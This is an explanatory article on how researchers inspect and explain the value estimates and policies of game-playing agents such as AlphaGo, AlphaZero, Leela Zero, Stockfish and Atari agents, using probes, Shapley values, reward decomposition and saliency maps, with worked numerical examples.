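# Inspecting and explaining the value estimates and policies of game-playing AI

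## What a game-playing agent computes, and what it means to inspect it

A game-playing agent is a computer system trained to choose moves in a game. The strongest agents for chess and Go learn a value estimate, which predicts the result from a given position, and a policy, which gives each available move a probability. Most of them also search, trying out sequences of moves before playing one. An agent's knowledge of what makes a position good is stored in millions of numerical weights, which are adjusted by training, not written by a programmer. Researchers are now trying to work out what these weights compute and how far a person can follow it. Board games suit this work. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that chess has a long written theory to compare an agent against, and that the truth about each position can ultimately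 be verified.

### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Go program from DeepMind, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. At move 37 of the second game it played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo team, explained in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *David Silver* episode that players learn to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's co-founder Hassabis (2026) recalls that professional commentators at first thought the move was a mistake, but that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo. AlphaGo won that game and took the match 4–1.

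Google, DeepMind's owner, wrote after the match that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human. Fan Hui, a professional who had lost to AlphaGo the previous October, says on Google Arts & Culture that the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations. The company's later web page, Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, shortens the phrase to a chance "of being used", which omits that the number is a forecast of human play. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the source of such forecasts, a policy network trained on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human player's move. The network predicted 57.0% of moves correctly in positions it had not seen, and AlphaGo's search took its starting probabilities from it.

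So the policy, if anything, steered the search away from move 37. The support for the move came from the search itself, which evaluated positions that could follow it and averaged the results into a number called the action value. Bailey, in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, infers that this number must have been very high to outweigh such a low starting probability.

We can't tell from either number what made the fifth line good in that position. Silver and colleagues published much more of AlphaGo's output for a different move, from an informal game against Fan Hui. They show the value network's evaluation of every possible next position, the action values computed in two separate ways, the policy's probabilities, the share of the search that each move received, and the principal variation, which is AlphaGo's expected line of play for both sides. Fan Hui afterwards preferred the reply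 that AlphaGo had predicted to the one he had played. These outputs are a good record of what AlphaGo computed about the move, but they don't include anything a Go teacher would recognise as a reason for playing it.

People explained the move afterwards. In September 2016 DeepMind published commentaries on the match by the professionals Fan Hui, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, which presented their analysis alongside AlphaGo's assessments during play, according to the American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries* (2016). In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), the Go website AI Sensei analyzed the game with KataGo, a newer open-source engine. KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. This is decent evidence that the move was sound, but no evidence about why AlphaGo chose it.

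The gap had practical consequences during the match. Silver recounts in the podcast interview that in roughly one game in five AlphaGo developed what the team called a delusion, a hole in its knowledge of the position that lasted for tens of moves. Lee found one in the fourth game and won. In the fifth game the team became convinced that AlphaGo was deluded again, and realised only in the last few moves that its forecast of a win had been right. The team could read the value estimate throughout, but could not tell whether it was well founded.

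### State, policy, value and return

The *state*, written s, is everything the agent receives about its situation. In chess that includes the placement of the pieces, the right to castle and the number of times a position has occurred, because all of these affect what can happen next. A *policy* p(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in state s. The *return*, R, is the total reward from now until the end of the game. In a video game it might be the points still to come, often with later points counting for less. In Go the reward is zero until the game ends and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so the return is the result of the game.

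The *value* of a state is the average return that follows from it when the players choose their moves by some policy p:

v_p(s) = E[R | s, moves drawn from p]

Silver and colleagues distinguish the value of a position under a given policy from v\*(s), its value under perfect play. A computer could in principle find v\*(s) by working through every continuation, but there are too many to do this for a whole game. Chess has about 35 legal moves per position and a game lasts about 80 moves, while Go has about 250 legal moves per position and a game lasts about 150. AlphaGo's designers instead approximated v\* with a value network trained to predict the winner of games that the agent's own policy played against itself. A value estimate can therefore be accurate for games between copies of the agent but misleading when a player plays differently.

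### The AlphaZero network

AlphaGo had separate networks for policy and value. AlphaZero, its successor, learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone, and uses a single network with two outputs:

(p, v) = f(z)

Here z is the state written as numbers. In the chess version described by McGrath and colleagues, the input is a stack of 119 boards of 8 × 8 squares. Each of the last eight positions takes 14 boards, which mark where each side's pieces stand and whether the position has repeated. The other seven hold the side to move, the castling rights and two move counters. The stack passes through 20 blocks, which form the network's shared torso. Block l computes zˡ = ReLU(zˡ⁻¹ + gˡ(zˡ⁻¹)), which adds a correction gˡ, computed from the block's input, to that input and sets negative results to zero. Each block outputs 8 × 8 × 256 = 16,384 activations, the internal numbers that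 most inspection methods work on.

The torso's final activations feed two small heads. The policy head turns them into probabilities over 73 kinds of movement from each of the 64 squares, and the value head turns them into one number that forecasts the game's result. Because the heads share a torso, finding a piece of chess knowledge in block 12 does not by itself show whether it contributes to the choice of move, the forecast, or both.

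Training starts from random weights. The system plays against itself, running 800 simulated lines of search for each move, and stores the positions. The policy head then learns to reproduce π, the proportions in which the search visited the moves, while the value head learns to predict the game's result R. For one position, leaving aside a term that keeps the weights small, the error that training reduces is

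(R − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

A better network improves the search, which then produces better targets for training the network. In the run that McGrath and colleagues studied, this loop ran for a million training steps, and self-play switched to an updated copy of the network every thousand steps.

The loop changes what a low probability means. In AlphaGo, 1 in 10,000 meant that strong human players would hardly ever choose the move. In AlphaZero, it would mean that the program's own searches in similar positions had hardly ever settled on it. The loop also corrected errors that nobody had explained. Silver told Communications of the ACM, in *Playing With, and Against, Computers*, that the team had collected 100 positions in which AlphaGo had "delusions". The trained AlphaZero evaluated all of them correctly, he said, without extra training aimed at them.

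### Agents that play without search

Many agents that researchers inspect, especially in mazes and video games, have no search procedure built in. The network takes the state as input and outputs a policy, which the agent uses directly to choose its action. One common design combines an *actor*, which is the policy, with a *critic*, which estimates value. After the agent acts, training compares the return with the critic's estimate. It then adjusts the weights to make that action more probable if the return was higher than the estimate, and less probable if it was lower.

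The critic is used only during training, so deleting it from the finished agent would not change how the agent plays. AlphaZero, by contrast, needs its value head to search in the normal way. Reading a critic's output during play can still be informative, particularly where the critic shares a torso with the actor.

Agents can play well without explicit search. Silver and colleagues trained one version of AlphaGo's policy network by playing it against earlier versions of itself and reinforcing the winning side's moves. Without search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move. Such a network may still do something like search internally, but this is an open question for each agent, and we can't answer it from the agent's outputs alone.

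### How the search picks a move

AlphaZero's search procedure is Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). It builds a tree of positions, one simulation at a time. Every simulation starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at each step taking the move with the highest score:

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's action value so far, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of earlier simulations that went through it, and N is the number that went through the position it is played from. The constant c sets the weight given to exploration. When the walk reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once. Its output p gives the probabilities for the new moves, and v is averaged into Q for each move along the path. AlphaGo mixed v with the result of a fast random playout to the end of the game. When the budget runs out, the engine plays the move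 with the most visits.

In this example, c = 1, N = 100, and there are two candidate moves. Move A has P = 0.6, Q = 0.10 and n = 60. Move B has P = 0.2, Q = 0.40 and n = 40.

| Move | Q | Exploration bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.6 × 10 / 61 ≈ 0.10 | ≈ 0.20 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.2 × 10 / 41 ≈ 0.05 | ≈ 0.45 |

The next simulation goes to B, although the policy gave A three times the probability. If the search stopped now, the engine would play A because it still has more visits. If the action values don't change, B will overtake A after 21 more simulations, and the engine would then play B. The network and its outputs for the position on the board are the same in both cases, so explaining the network alone doesn't explain the engine's move.

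The same formula illustrates Bailey's point about move 37. Suppose the search gave the move a prior of 0.0001 (AlphaGo's real settings differed from this simplified version). After 10,000 simulations, an untried move with that prior has a bonus of 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01, and a single visit halves it. From then on, almost all of the move's score has to come from Q.

How well a policy network guides a search depends on more than how well it plays on its own. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaGo's search worked better with the network trained to imitate humans than with the network trained to win, although the second was the stronger player. They write that this is presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the network trained to win concentrated on a single best one. Researchers therefore differ in which parts of an agent they study. McGrath and colleagues examine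 the network alone, to capture what they call the "intuitive" side of play. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, also use the search tree, because network and search play different roles in deciding the move.

### Tools for looking inside

Most of the work uses a handful of methods. One is the *saliency map*, which scores each square or pixel by how much it affects an output. A researcher might delete a white knight from the input, see the value estimate fall from 0.3 to −0.2, and give the knight a score of 0.5. Other versions calculate the effect of a very small change to each input number. This suits photographs, where shades vary gradually, better than chess inputs, where a knight is either on a square or not.

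A *probe* is a small model that predicts a chosen property, or concept, from the activations. The concept must be something that can be scored, such as 1 if the side to move has both its bishops and 0 otherwise. The researcher collects activations from many positions, fits a weight for each activation, and tests the weighted sum w·z + b on positions not used in the fitting. As controls, McGrath and colleagues also fit the same kind of probe to the raw input, to see what the network's computation has added, and to random numbers, to check that the method does not find patterns where there are none.

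The remaining tools change the computation while it runs. *Ablation* sets some activations to zero to see what the agent can no longer do. *Activation patching* replaces them with activations from another input. For example, given two chess positions that differ only in whether a pawn guards one square, one can copy the activations for that square from the run on the first position into the run on the second and see whether the preferred move changes. *Steering* makes some behaviour more or less likely by adding a chosen direction w to the activations z, giving z + αw, where the number α sets the strength of the change.

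Probes show that information is present in a layer, but not whether the agent uses it. In one sense all the information is present from the start, since no layer can contain information about the position that the input lacked. McGrath and colleagues therefore suggest thinking of layers as making information available to an observer with limited computing power. An encrypted photograph, for example, contains as much information as the original, but it is far harder to see anything in it. A successful linear probe means that a property is easy to read off at that layer, though the agent may not use it. AlphaZero's input includes a count of the moves played so far, and a probe could probably recover that count from the early blocks whether or not it ever affected a choice of move. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that their probing measures correlation, not causation.

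To show that a network uses a piece of information, one has to intervene on it and see the output change as the hypothesis predicts. Zeroing a few hundred activations can put the network in a state that no real position would produce, in which case bad play shows only that something broke. Patching in activations from another real position is usually safer, though the resulting mixture may also be unlike anything in the training data. An ablation that has no effect does not prove that the information was unused, since another part of the network may hold a copy.

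### What an explanation should achieve

People want several things from an explanation of a move, including that it be faithful and that a person can understand it. A *faithful* explanation matches the computation that produced the decision. McGrath and colleagues contrast this with "some alternative rationalisation", a story that fits the move but has nothing to do with how the agent chose it. An explanation can meet one of these aims without the other. A complete log of the search behind AlphaGo's move 37, with every weight and activation, would be perfectly faithful, but no human could read it. A good player can follow the professionals' commentaries on the move, but these may describe only the reasons a human would have needed, not AlphaGo's own. The two aims would conflict badly if an agent's internal concepts bore no resemblance to human ones, so McGrath and colleagues begin by asking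 whether the two are similar.

The third aim is usefulness, which depends on who is using the explanation. A player who wants to improve can learn from a commentary that is wrong about the machine, as long as it is right about Go. Schut and colleagues test this kind of usefulness directly by checking whether chess grandmasters choose better moves after studying AlphaZero's. An engineer looking for the next delusion, or anyone who must hold the operator of a deployed system to account, needs the commentary to be faithful as well. An explanation can also look informative without being useful. McGrath and colleagues cite work in which explanations drawn from a trained network and from an untrained one were visually indistinguishable.

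## What the value estimate says and what it is made of

A value estimate forecasts how the agent's own games would end from a position. AlphaZero scores a chess win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, so v = 0.3 means an expected average of 0.3 per game for the side to move. In tournament scoring, where a draw is worth half a point, that is (0.3 + 1) / 2, or 65% of the points. An estimate of 0.3 is not the position's result under perfect play, which can only be 1, 0 or −1.

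The training games also differed from ordinary play. In the training run that McGrath and colleagues studied, the system added random noise to the policy's probabilities and chose the first thirty half-moves of each game partly at random. In 80% of the games, a side resigned once its estimated share of the points fell to 5% or less (v ≤ −0.9). The value estimate therefore helped to produce its own training data. If the estimate was wrongly this low for a defensible position, the side resigned in these games and the recorded loss reinforced the mistake. The system played the other 20% of games to the end, which could expose such errors.

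A single value also doesn't show how likely a draw is. Some networks for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, instead output three probabilities, for a win (W), a draw (D) and a loss (L). The value is then W − L. A position that will probably be drawn might get W = 0.05, D = 0.90 and L = 0.05, and a wild attacking position W = 0.5, D = 0 and L = 0.5. Both have a value of 0, but a player who needs a win in the last round of a tournament would much prefer the second.

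### Centipawns and calibration

Many chess engines report their evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +200 means that White's advantage is worth roughly two extra pawns, as Tang, Davulcu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PAWN*. To turn centipawns into a probability, Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, uses a formula from the chess website Lichess:

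p(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368·s))

An advantage of one pawn (s = 100) gives White a p of 59%, two pawns 68% and five pawns 86%. The curve flattens because an extra pawn matters less to a side that is already winning. p makes more sense as White's expected score than as the probability that White wins, which is what Spinnato calls it, because a board with only the two kings gets 50% even though neither side can win.

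Value estimates are well calibrated if they match the average results of the games they forecast. To test this, researchers sort positions from finished games into bands by value estimate, then compare the average estimate in each band with the average result. If positions rated around 0.3 went on to average 0.3, the agent is well calibrated in that range. The test needs many separate games because positions from the same game share one result. The games should also be the agent's own, since its estimates may not hold for other players.

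Passing this calibration test is a fairly weak guarantee. An agent that gave every position the overall average result as its value would pass. Errors in opposite directions cancel out among positions with similar estimates, and a rare type of position hardly affects the average, so AlphaGo could have had its "delusions" and still been well calibrated. Calibration also doesn't show that the network gives equivalent positions the same value.

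### Rebuilding the value from chess concepts

Suppose the forecast is sound. A chess player would still want to know what it rests on, and McGrath and colleagues approached this by trying to predict AlphaZero's value from concepts that people already use. They fitted the formula

v ≈ tanh(w·c + b)

where c is a list of concept scores for the position, w holds one weight per concept, and b is a constant. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, as the last step of AlphaZero's value head does. They fitted the weights on 100,000 positions, tested them on another 30,000, and repeated this for networks saved at different points in training. The fit minimised the average absolute error, because minimising the squared error had made the pieces come out too cheap.

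In one version, the concepts were simply the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The weights approached the values in chess books by about 128,000 training steps out of a million. Tang and colleagues list piece values that DeepMind derived from AlphaZero in a similar way in 2020, along with the traditional ones and those that grandmaster Larry Kaufman proposed in 2022 for middlegames with queens:

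| | Pawn | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| From AlphaZero | 1 | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.5 |
| Kaufman | 1 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 5 | 9.75 |

A second version used six broader concepts, scored by the chess engine Stockfish 8: material, imbalance (a bonus for certain combinations of pieces), king safety, mobility, threats and space. Material began to predict AlphaZero's value at around 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility did so from 32,000. Space began to contribute late and never got much weight, and imbalance contributed almost nothing.

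Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, reached similar conclusions by reading AlphaZero's games. Before seeing these results, he looked through random samples of 100 games between earlier and later versions of the network. He thought the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude grasp of material, the one at 32,000 had a solid grasp, and the main advance by 64,000 was in king safety. This agreement makes it more likely that the changing weights reflect a real change in how AlphaZero played.

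The formula takes its inputs from Stockfish's scoring functions, not from the network's activations, so it doesn't show that AlphaZero adds up material, mobility and king safety. If a network computed only mobility, a formula based on material alone would still predict its output quite well, because the side with more pieces usually has more moves available. But that formula would be wrong about how the network worked. The weights also depend on which positions and concepts are included in the fit.

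Chess often doesn't allow the natural remedy, which is to change one concept and hold the others fixed. McGrath and colleagues describe a queen pinned against its own king, where moving the queen away to prevent its capture would put the king in check.

### Taking pieces off the board

Pieces are easier to manipulate than concepts, because one can remove a piece and re-evaluate the position. Tang and colleagues define the value of a piece x in a position P as E(P) − E(P without x), where E is the engine's evaluation. They used Stockfish 17 to compute over 12 million such values for positions from grandmaster games, then trained networks to predict them. A network given only the piece's type, colour and square was off by 78 centipawns on average. Adding a summary of the whole board cut the error to 65. For two black bishops on g7 in different games, the second network predicted values of 453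 and 950 centipawns to Black, while the first predicted 539 for both. An error of 65 centipawns is more than half a pawn, so these predictions are only a rough substitute for running the engine.

Removing one piece at a time has a flaw as an explanation. If two rooks guard the same vital square, removing either may change nothing, and both look worthless. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, deals with this by considering every order in which the pieces could be added to an empty board, and averaging what a piece adds when its turn comes. Spinnato applied it to the n pieces other than the kings:

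φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of pieces that leaves out piece i. The term f(S) is White's expected score with only the kings and the pieces in S on the board. The fraction is the share of orderings of the pieces in which exactly the pieces in S come before i.

Spinnato gives enough evaluations to work through a small case, with a white rook against a black queen:

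| Pieces besides the kings | White's expected score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.500 |
| White rook | 0.983 |
| Black queen | 0.017 |
| Both | 0.277 |

If the rook comes first, it adds 0.983 − 0.500 = 0.483. If it comes after the queen, it adds 0.277 − 0.017 = 0.260. Its Shapley value is the average, about 0.372. The queen's is the average of −0.483 and −0.706, about −0.595. Added to 0.5, the two values give the engine's evaluation, 0.5 + 0.372 − 0.595 = 0.277. Using the effects of removing each piece from the full position, 0.260 and −0.706, would give 0.054 instead.

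Shapley values add up this way, but each one describes many boards at once. Spinnato's original position has a second white rook and a score of exactly 0.5. Each rook gets +0.28 and the queen −0.56. Taking the second rook off the board lowers White's score by only 0.22, because the 0.28 is an average that also includes what the rook would add on boards without the queen or the other rook. Spinnato warns that players can't use the values to predict what would happen if a piece were removed, or to decide which piece to move.

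Many of the boards involved could never occur in a game, and some are illegal. For example, removing a piece that shields a king can mean that the player to move is already giving check. Tang and colleagues skip such cases, and lose about 1% of their values to these and to irregularities in the engine's output. Spinnato lets the other side move instead and, if the position is still illegal, enters a score of 0.5. Both of Spinnato's fixes can distort the result, since having the move may decide the game and 0.5 may be far from any sensible evaluation. With a network such as AlphaZero, whose input includes the previous seven positions, one must also decide whether to remove the piece from those positions.

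Neither method can give the king a value, since no engine evaluates a board without one. Spinnato analyses a game between Denis Khismatullin and Pavel Eljanov in which the best move is a king move, 44 Kg1, and the values can't show why the king matters.

Computing time is another limit. The number of boards to evaluate doubles with each piece, and 14 pieces took about five minutes, so positions with more pieces need sampling.

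Within these limits, the values can reveal things a student might overlook. In one of Spinnato's positions, a white pawn counts in Black's favour because without it White would have a checkmate in several variations. In another, Black's trapped rook is worth 0.32 to Black, while White's free rook is worth 0.56 to White. These values come from Stockfish searching each board for a tenth of a second, so they reflect both what its network has learned and what its search finds.

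### What Stockfish's network values

Shapley values can also divide credit among concepts. Pálsson and Björnsson (2023), in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, did this for Stockfish 14.1, which was suitable because it contained two evaluation functions. The older one, written by hand, adds up scores for 13 concepts. The newer one is a small neural network that made the engine about 80 Elo points stronger when introduced. Pálsson and Björnsson ran both functions on 100,000 positions, without search, and measured how much each concept contributed to a linear prediction of each function's output. A contribution of 0.1 means that the concept accounts for a tenth of the variation in that output across positions.

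| Concept | Hand-written function | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 |
| Winnable (how easily an advantage can be converted) | 0.147 | 0.187 |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 |

The 13 contributions add up to 1.00 for the hand-written function, as they should, since it is a sum of those concepts. For the network they add up to about 0.75, but Pálsson and Björnsson also report that a linear combination of the concepts explains less than half of its variation. These two figures are hard to reconcile. By either figure, the 13 concepts don't account for a good part of what the network computes.

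Despite the fall in king safety from 0.086 to 0.019, the network probably does assess king safety, but in a way that Stockfish's formula doesn't capture. Pálsson and Björnsson looked at positions in which the two functions disagreed about who was clearly better. The hand-written function often exaggerated the danger when a rook or queen could attack the king at once, and the network evaluated these attacks more realistically. The network was also better at spotting forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote. AlphaZero's weight on "king safety" is likewise the weight on a formula that Stockfish's programmers wrote, so it may not reflect how AlphaZero assesses king safety.

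### Where Leela Zero keeps its value

The discussion so far covers only the value head's inputs and outputs. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (2023), by Haoxing Du, examines the weights of Leela Zero, an open-source Go program that closely copies AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo trained without human games. Leela Zero's largest network has 40 blocks, each of which outputs 256 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for each of the 19 × 19 points on the board.

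The value head combines the 256 channels into one 19 × 19 grid, which Du calls the value board. It then computes 256 numbers from this grid, takes their weighted sum, and passes the sum through tanh to get the value. Working backwards, Du found that only 55 of the 256 numbers matter. Six raise the estimate for the player to move and 49 lower it, while the weights on the other 201 are practically zero.

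Each of the 55 reads the value board in a checkerboard pattern. The six positive ones draw on one set of alternating points, and the 49 negative ones on a similar set shifted by one column. The network uses this grid to store a judgement about the whole game, so a high number at one point doesn't mean that the stones there are strong. Du doesn't explain the pattern. Researchers have traced the checkerboards that image networks often produce to layers that skip or merge pixels, but Leela Zero has no such layers.

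Reading the weights this way shows exactly how the last step works, which no regression on concepts can do. In one example, the value is −0.938 with White to move. Leela Zero plays Go under rules that don't allow draws, so this means White has about a 3% chance of winning. We can trace that number back to the value board and from there to the 256 channels, but nearly all the channels contribute, and the Go knowledge is in the 40 blocks that produce them. Du suggests testing whether the network counts territory, the points each player surrounds, but did not run that test. The policy head uses the same channels with different weights, which is one reason the two heads can rate a move differently.

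### Splitting the value by type of reward and by time

Where a game gives rewards from several sources, an agent can learn a separate estimate for each source. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, start from the action value Q(s, a), the total reward that an agent expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. If the reward is a sum of types c, so is the action value:

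Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

One of their test games is Lunar Lander, in which the agent fires a spacecraft's engines to land it safely. With invented numbers for two actions, a decomposition might look like this:

| Type of reward | Fire main engine | Do nothing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty | −5 | −30 | +25 |
| Landing bonus | 90 | 70 | +20 |
| Fuel | −20 | −5 | −15 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | +30 |

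The totals show only that firing is better. The last column shows that it uses fuel but makes a crash less likely and a landing more likely. To keep explanations short when there are many reward types, Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Here the crash penalty alone is enough, since its advantage of 25 is larger than the fuel disadvantage of 15.

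The designer has to build this decomposition in before training. The game must provide each type of reward separately, the network needs an output for each type, and the learning rule has to keep the parts consistent. An earlier method, HRA, trained each part as if the agent would afterwards pursue only that type of reward. In a small grid game, its agent stopped directly below a treasure and kept walking into a wall. The decomposed values showed why. Taking the treasure would have ended the game, and the estimate for gold included later gold that the agent as a whole was never going to collect.

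Juozapaitis and colleagues instead update every part using the next action with the highest total value. They prove that this method converges to the correct parts when the values fit in a table. Their grid game was small enough to calculate the exact values, and the neural-network version of their method came very close to them, while HRA was far off. Comparing estimates with exact values is a much stronger test than calibration, but it is only possible in tiny games.

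Later work has made the approach easier to apply. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* extends it to a broad class of actor-critic agents, to help find out why training fails. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model reads the reward function's code and rewrites it to return the parts separately, which saves the designer some work.

An action value can also be split by when the rewards arrive. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, give the example of a drone with two routes. Going up leads to a treasure worth 4 points, and going down leads to four coins worth 1 point each. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95. The action values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down, which look much alike, but the expected rewards at each step are very different:

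- Up: 0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26
- Down: 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81

Both routes offer 4 points, and the drone prefers the coins because they come sooner. Nobody can recover these lists from the totals, so the network needs extra outputs and a training rule that compares predictions step by step. Towers and colleagues retrained existing agents for Atari video games this way, and they scored close to the originals. The explanations describe the retrained agent, which may not make its choices for the same reasons as the original. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) splits the value by both type and time.

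### Testing a critic by editing the scene

Most trained agents have no such outputs, but we can still change the input and see how the value changes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* with the critic of an agent that plays Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent gets 1 point the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or mining a diamond, and gains or loses 0.1 with each change in its health. Naderi and colleagues edited one feature of a scene at a time and counted how often the critic's values were in the order that the game's rules suggest.

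Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. In 95.6% of 3,483 scenes, the critic gave a higher value when both the diamond and the pickaxe were present than when only one or neither was. An agent that had only learned to associate diamonds with reward would also have valued a diamond it couldn't mine. For iron and a stone pickaxe, the figure was 87.7%. Random values would pass each of these tests 25% of the time. The critic also valued a ripe plant, which the agent can eat, above an unripe one in 99.3% of scenes, compared with 50% for random values.

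The tests by Naderi and colleagues support the claim that the critic has learned which combinations of things lead to reward. This is narrower than their conclusion that the critic contains an implicit model of the world, because the tests don't show that it predicts what the world will look like next. The diamond, iron and plant scenes all came from the moment just before the agent succeeded, and all the results come from a single training run.

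The critic also relied heavily on a shortcut. Its estimates started high in each game and fell to nearly zero as the agent collected achievements. The agent has no memory, so Naderi and colleagues suspected that the critic was using the inventory as a record of which rewards had already been collected. They swapped inventories between early and late scenes from the same game. In 89.1% of 10,000 pairs, both scenes received a lower value with the late inventory than with the early one. This shortcut can cause errors. For example, the critic typically gave a scene with stone a lower value with the pickaxe needed to mine it than without.

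The critic's low value estimates late in the game were a clue to why the agent ended 69% of its games by walking into lava. Just before it did so, the estimate was below zero in 72% of cases, and food, water or energy was almost always running out. The game's scoring had no penalty for dying in lava but deducted 0.1 for each point of health lost to starvation. Naderi and colleagues trained a new agent with a penalty of 2 points for dying. It learned not to walk into lava and did better than the first agent at the two hardest achievements. The critic's estimates had helped locate a fault in the reward, but it took the second training run to confirm it.

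## Which parts of the board or screen drive a decision

Naderi and colleagues had to choose which features of a scene to edit before they could test the critic. A saliency map covers the whole input, so it avoids that choice. But a screen has no pieces to remove one by one, and painting a patch grey would add edges and a colour that may never appear in the game.

### Blurring the screen

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred the patch instead. Their agents were actor-critic networks with a memory of earlier frames. For one frame, the procedure is:

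1. Run the agent on the frame, an 80 × 80 greyscale image. Record its value estimate V and the list u of raw scores, one per action, that it converts into move probabilities.
2. Blur a small round patch centred on one pixel, leaving the earlier frames as they were. If the ball is there, its pixels spread out and its position becomes uncertain.
3. Run the agent on the altered frame to get u′ and V′.
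4. Score the patch for the policy and for the value estimate:

S_policy = ½‖u − u′‖²  and  S_value = ½(V − V′)²

5. Repeat this at every fifth pixel in each direction, then colour the frame blue where the policy score is high and red where the value score is high.

The term ‖u − u′‖² is the sum of the squared changes in all the actions' scores.

The maps led Greydanus and colleagues to revise their explanation of how their Pong agent won. It beat the game's built-in opponent over 95% of the time, often with one unreturnable shot. From watching it play, they had assumed that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. But as the agent lined up the shot, the map highlighted little except the agent's paddle, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent had memorised a sequence of moves that works because the opponent is fully predictable. This is plausible,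 but they didn't test it, for example by changing how the opponent moves.

In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps showed that several weak agents reacted to the corridors but not to the ghosts they were supposed to avoid. This led Greydanus and colleagues to check the reward, and they found that it included no penalty for being caught by a ghost.

To test the maps on a case where they knew the right answer, they also trained some agents to imitate an expert agent, with a few extra pixels at the top of the screen that showed the expert's move. For a control group, those pixels were random. Both groups played at least as well as the human baseline and their play looked alike, but only the first group's maps centred on the extra pixels. When 31 students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 35.5% picked the control agent as the more robust. After watching again with the maps, 58.1% did.

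### Scoring one chess move

S_policy adds up the changes in score for all actions, regardless of which one the agent chose. If blurring a patch raised every action's score by the same amount, the patch would look important even though the move probabilities had not changed. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) proposed SARFA, a method for explaining one chosen action. Its main example is a chess position in which White's bishop moves to b6 and traps a black rook and queen. The move works because a white knight protects the bishop. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but older methods highlight it because removing it makes all of White's moves worse. These methods can also highlight a black pawn because removing it makes a different bishop move attractive.

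SARFA therefore demands two things of an important piece. Removing it should hurt the chosen move in particular (specificity), and should not reshuffle the other moves (relevance). For specificity, the method turns the action values into shares,

P(a) = exp Q(a) / Σ exp Q(b)

where the sum runs over all moves b, and takes Δp, the fall in the chosen move's share when the piece disappears. For relevance, it computes the same kind of shares among the other moves only, measures how far they shift with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D (which is zero if nothing shifts), and sets K = 1/(1 + D). The saliency is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low:

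S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Here is an invented case with three legal moves, whose values are 2 for the chosen move and 1 for each of the others:

| Piece removed | Chosen move | Other moves | Δp | K | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White queen | −1 | −2, −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White knight | 0 | 1, 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.59 |
| Black pawn | 2 | 3, 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

The queen drops out entirely. With these numbers, the relevance term lowers the pawn's score only slightly, from 0.50. The scores also depend on the units of Q, since counting in centipawns instead of pawns multiplies every difference by 100.

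Puri and colleagues tested the maps on 40 players rated 1600 to 2000, who tried to solve fifteen puzzles of average difficulty 1800. Each puzzle came either without a map or with one of three kinds:

| | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No map | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Fall in the chosen move's value | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

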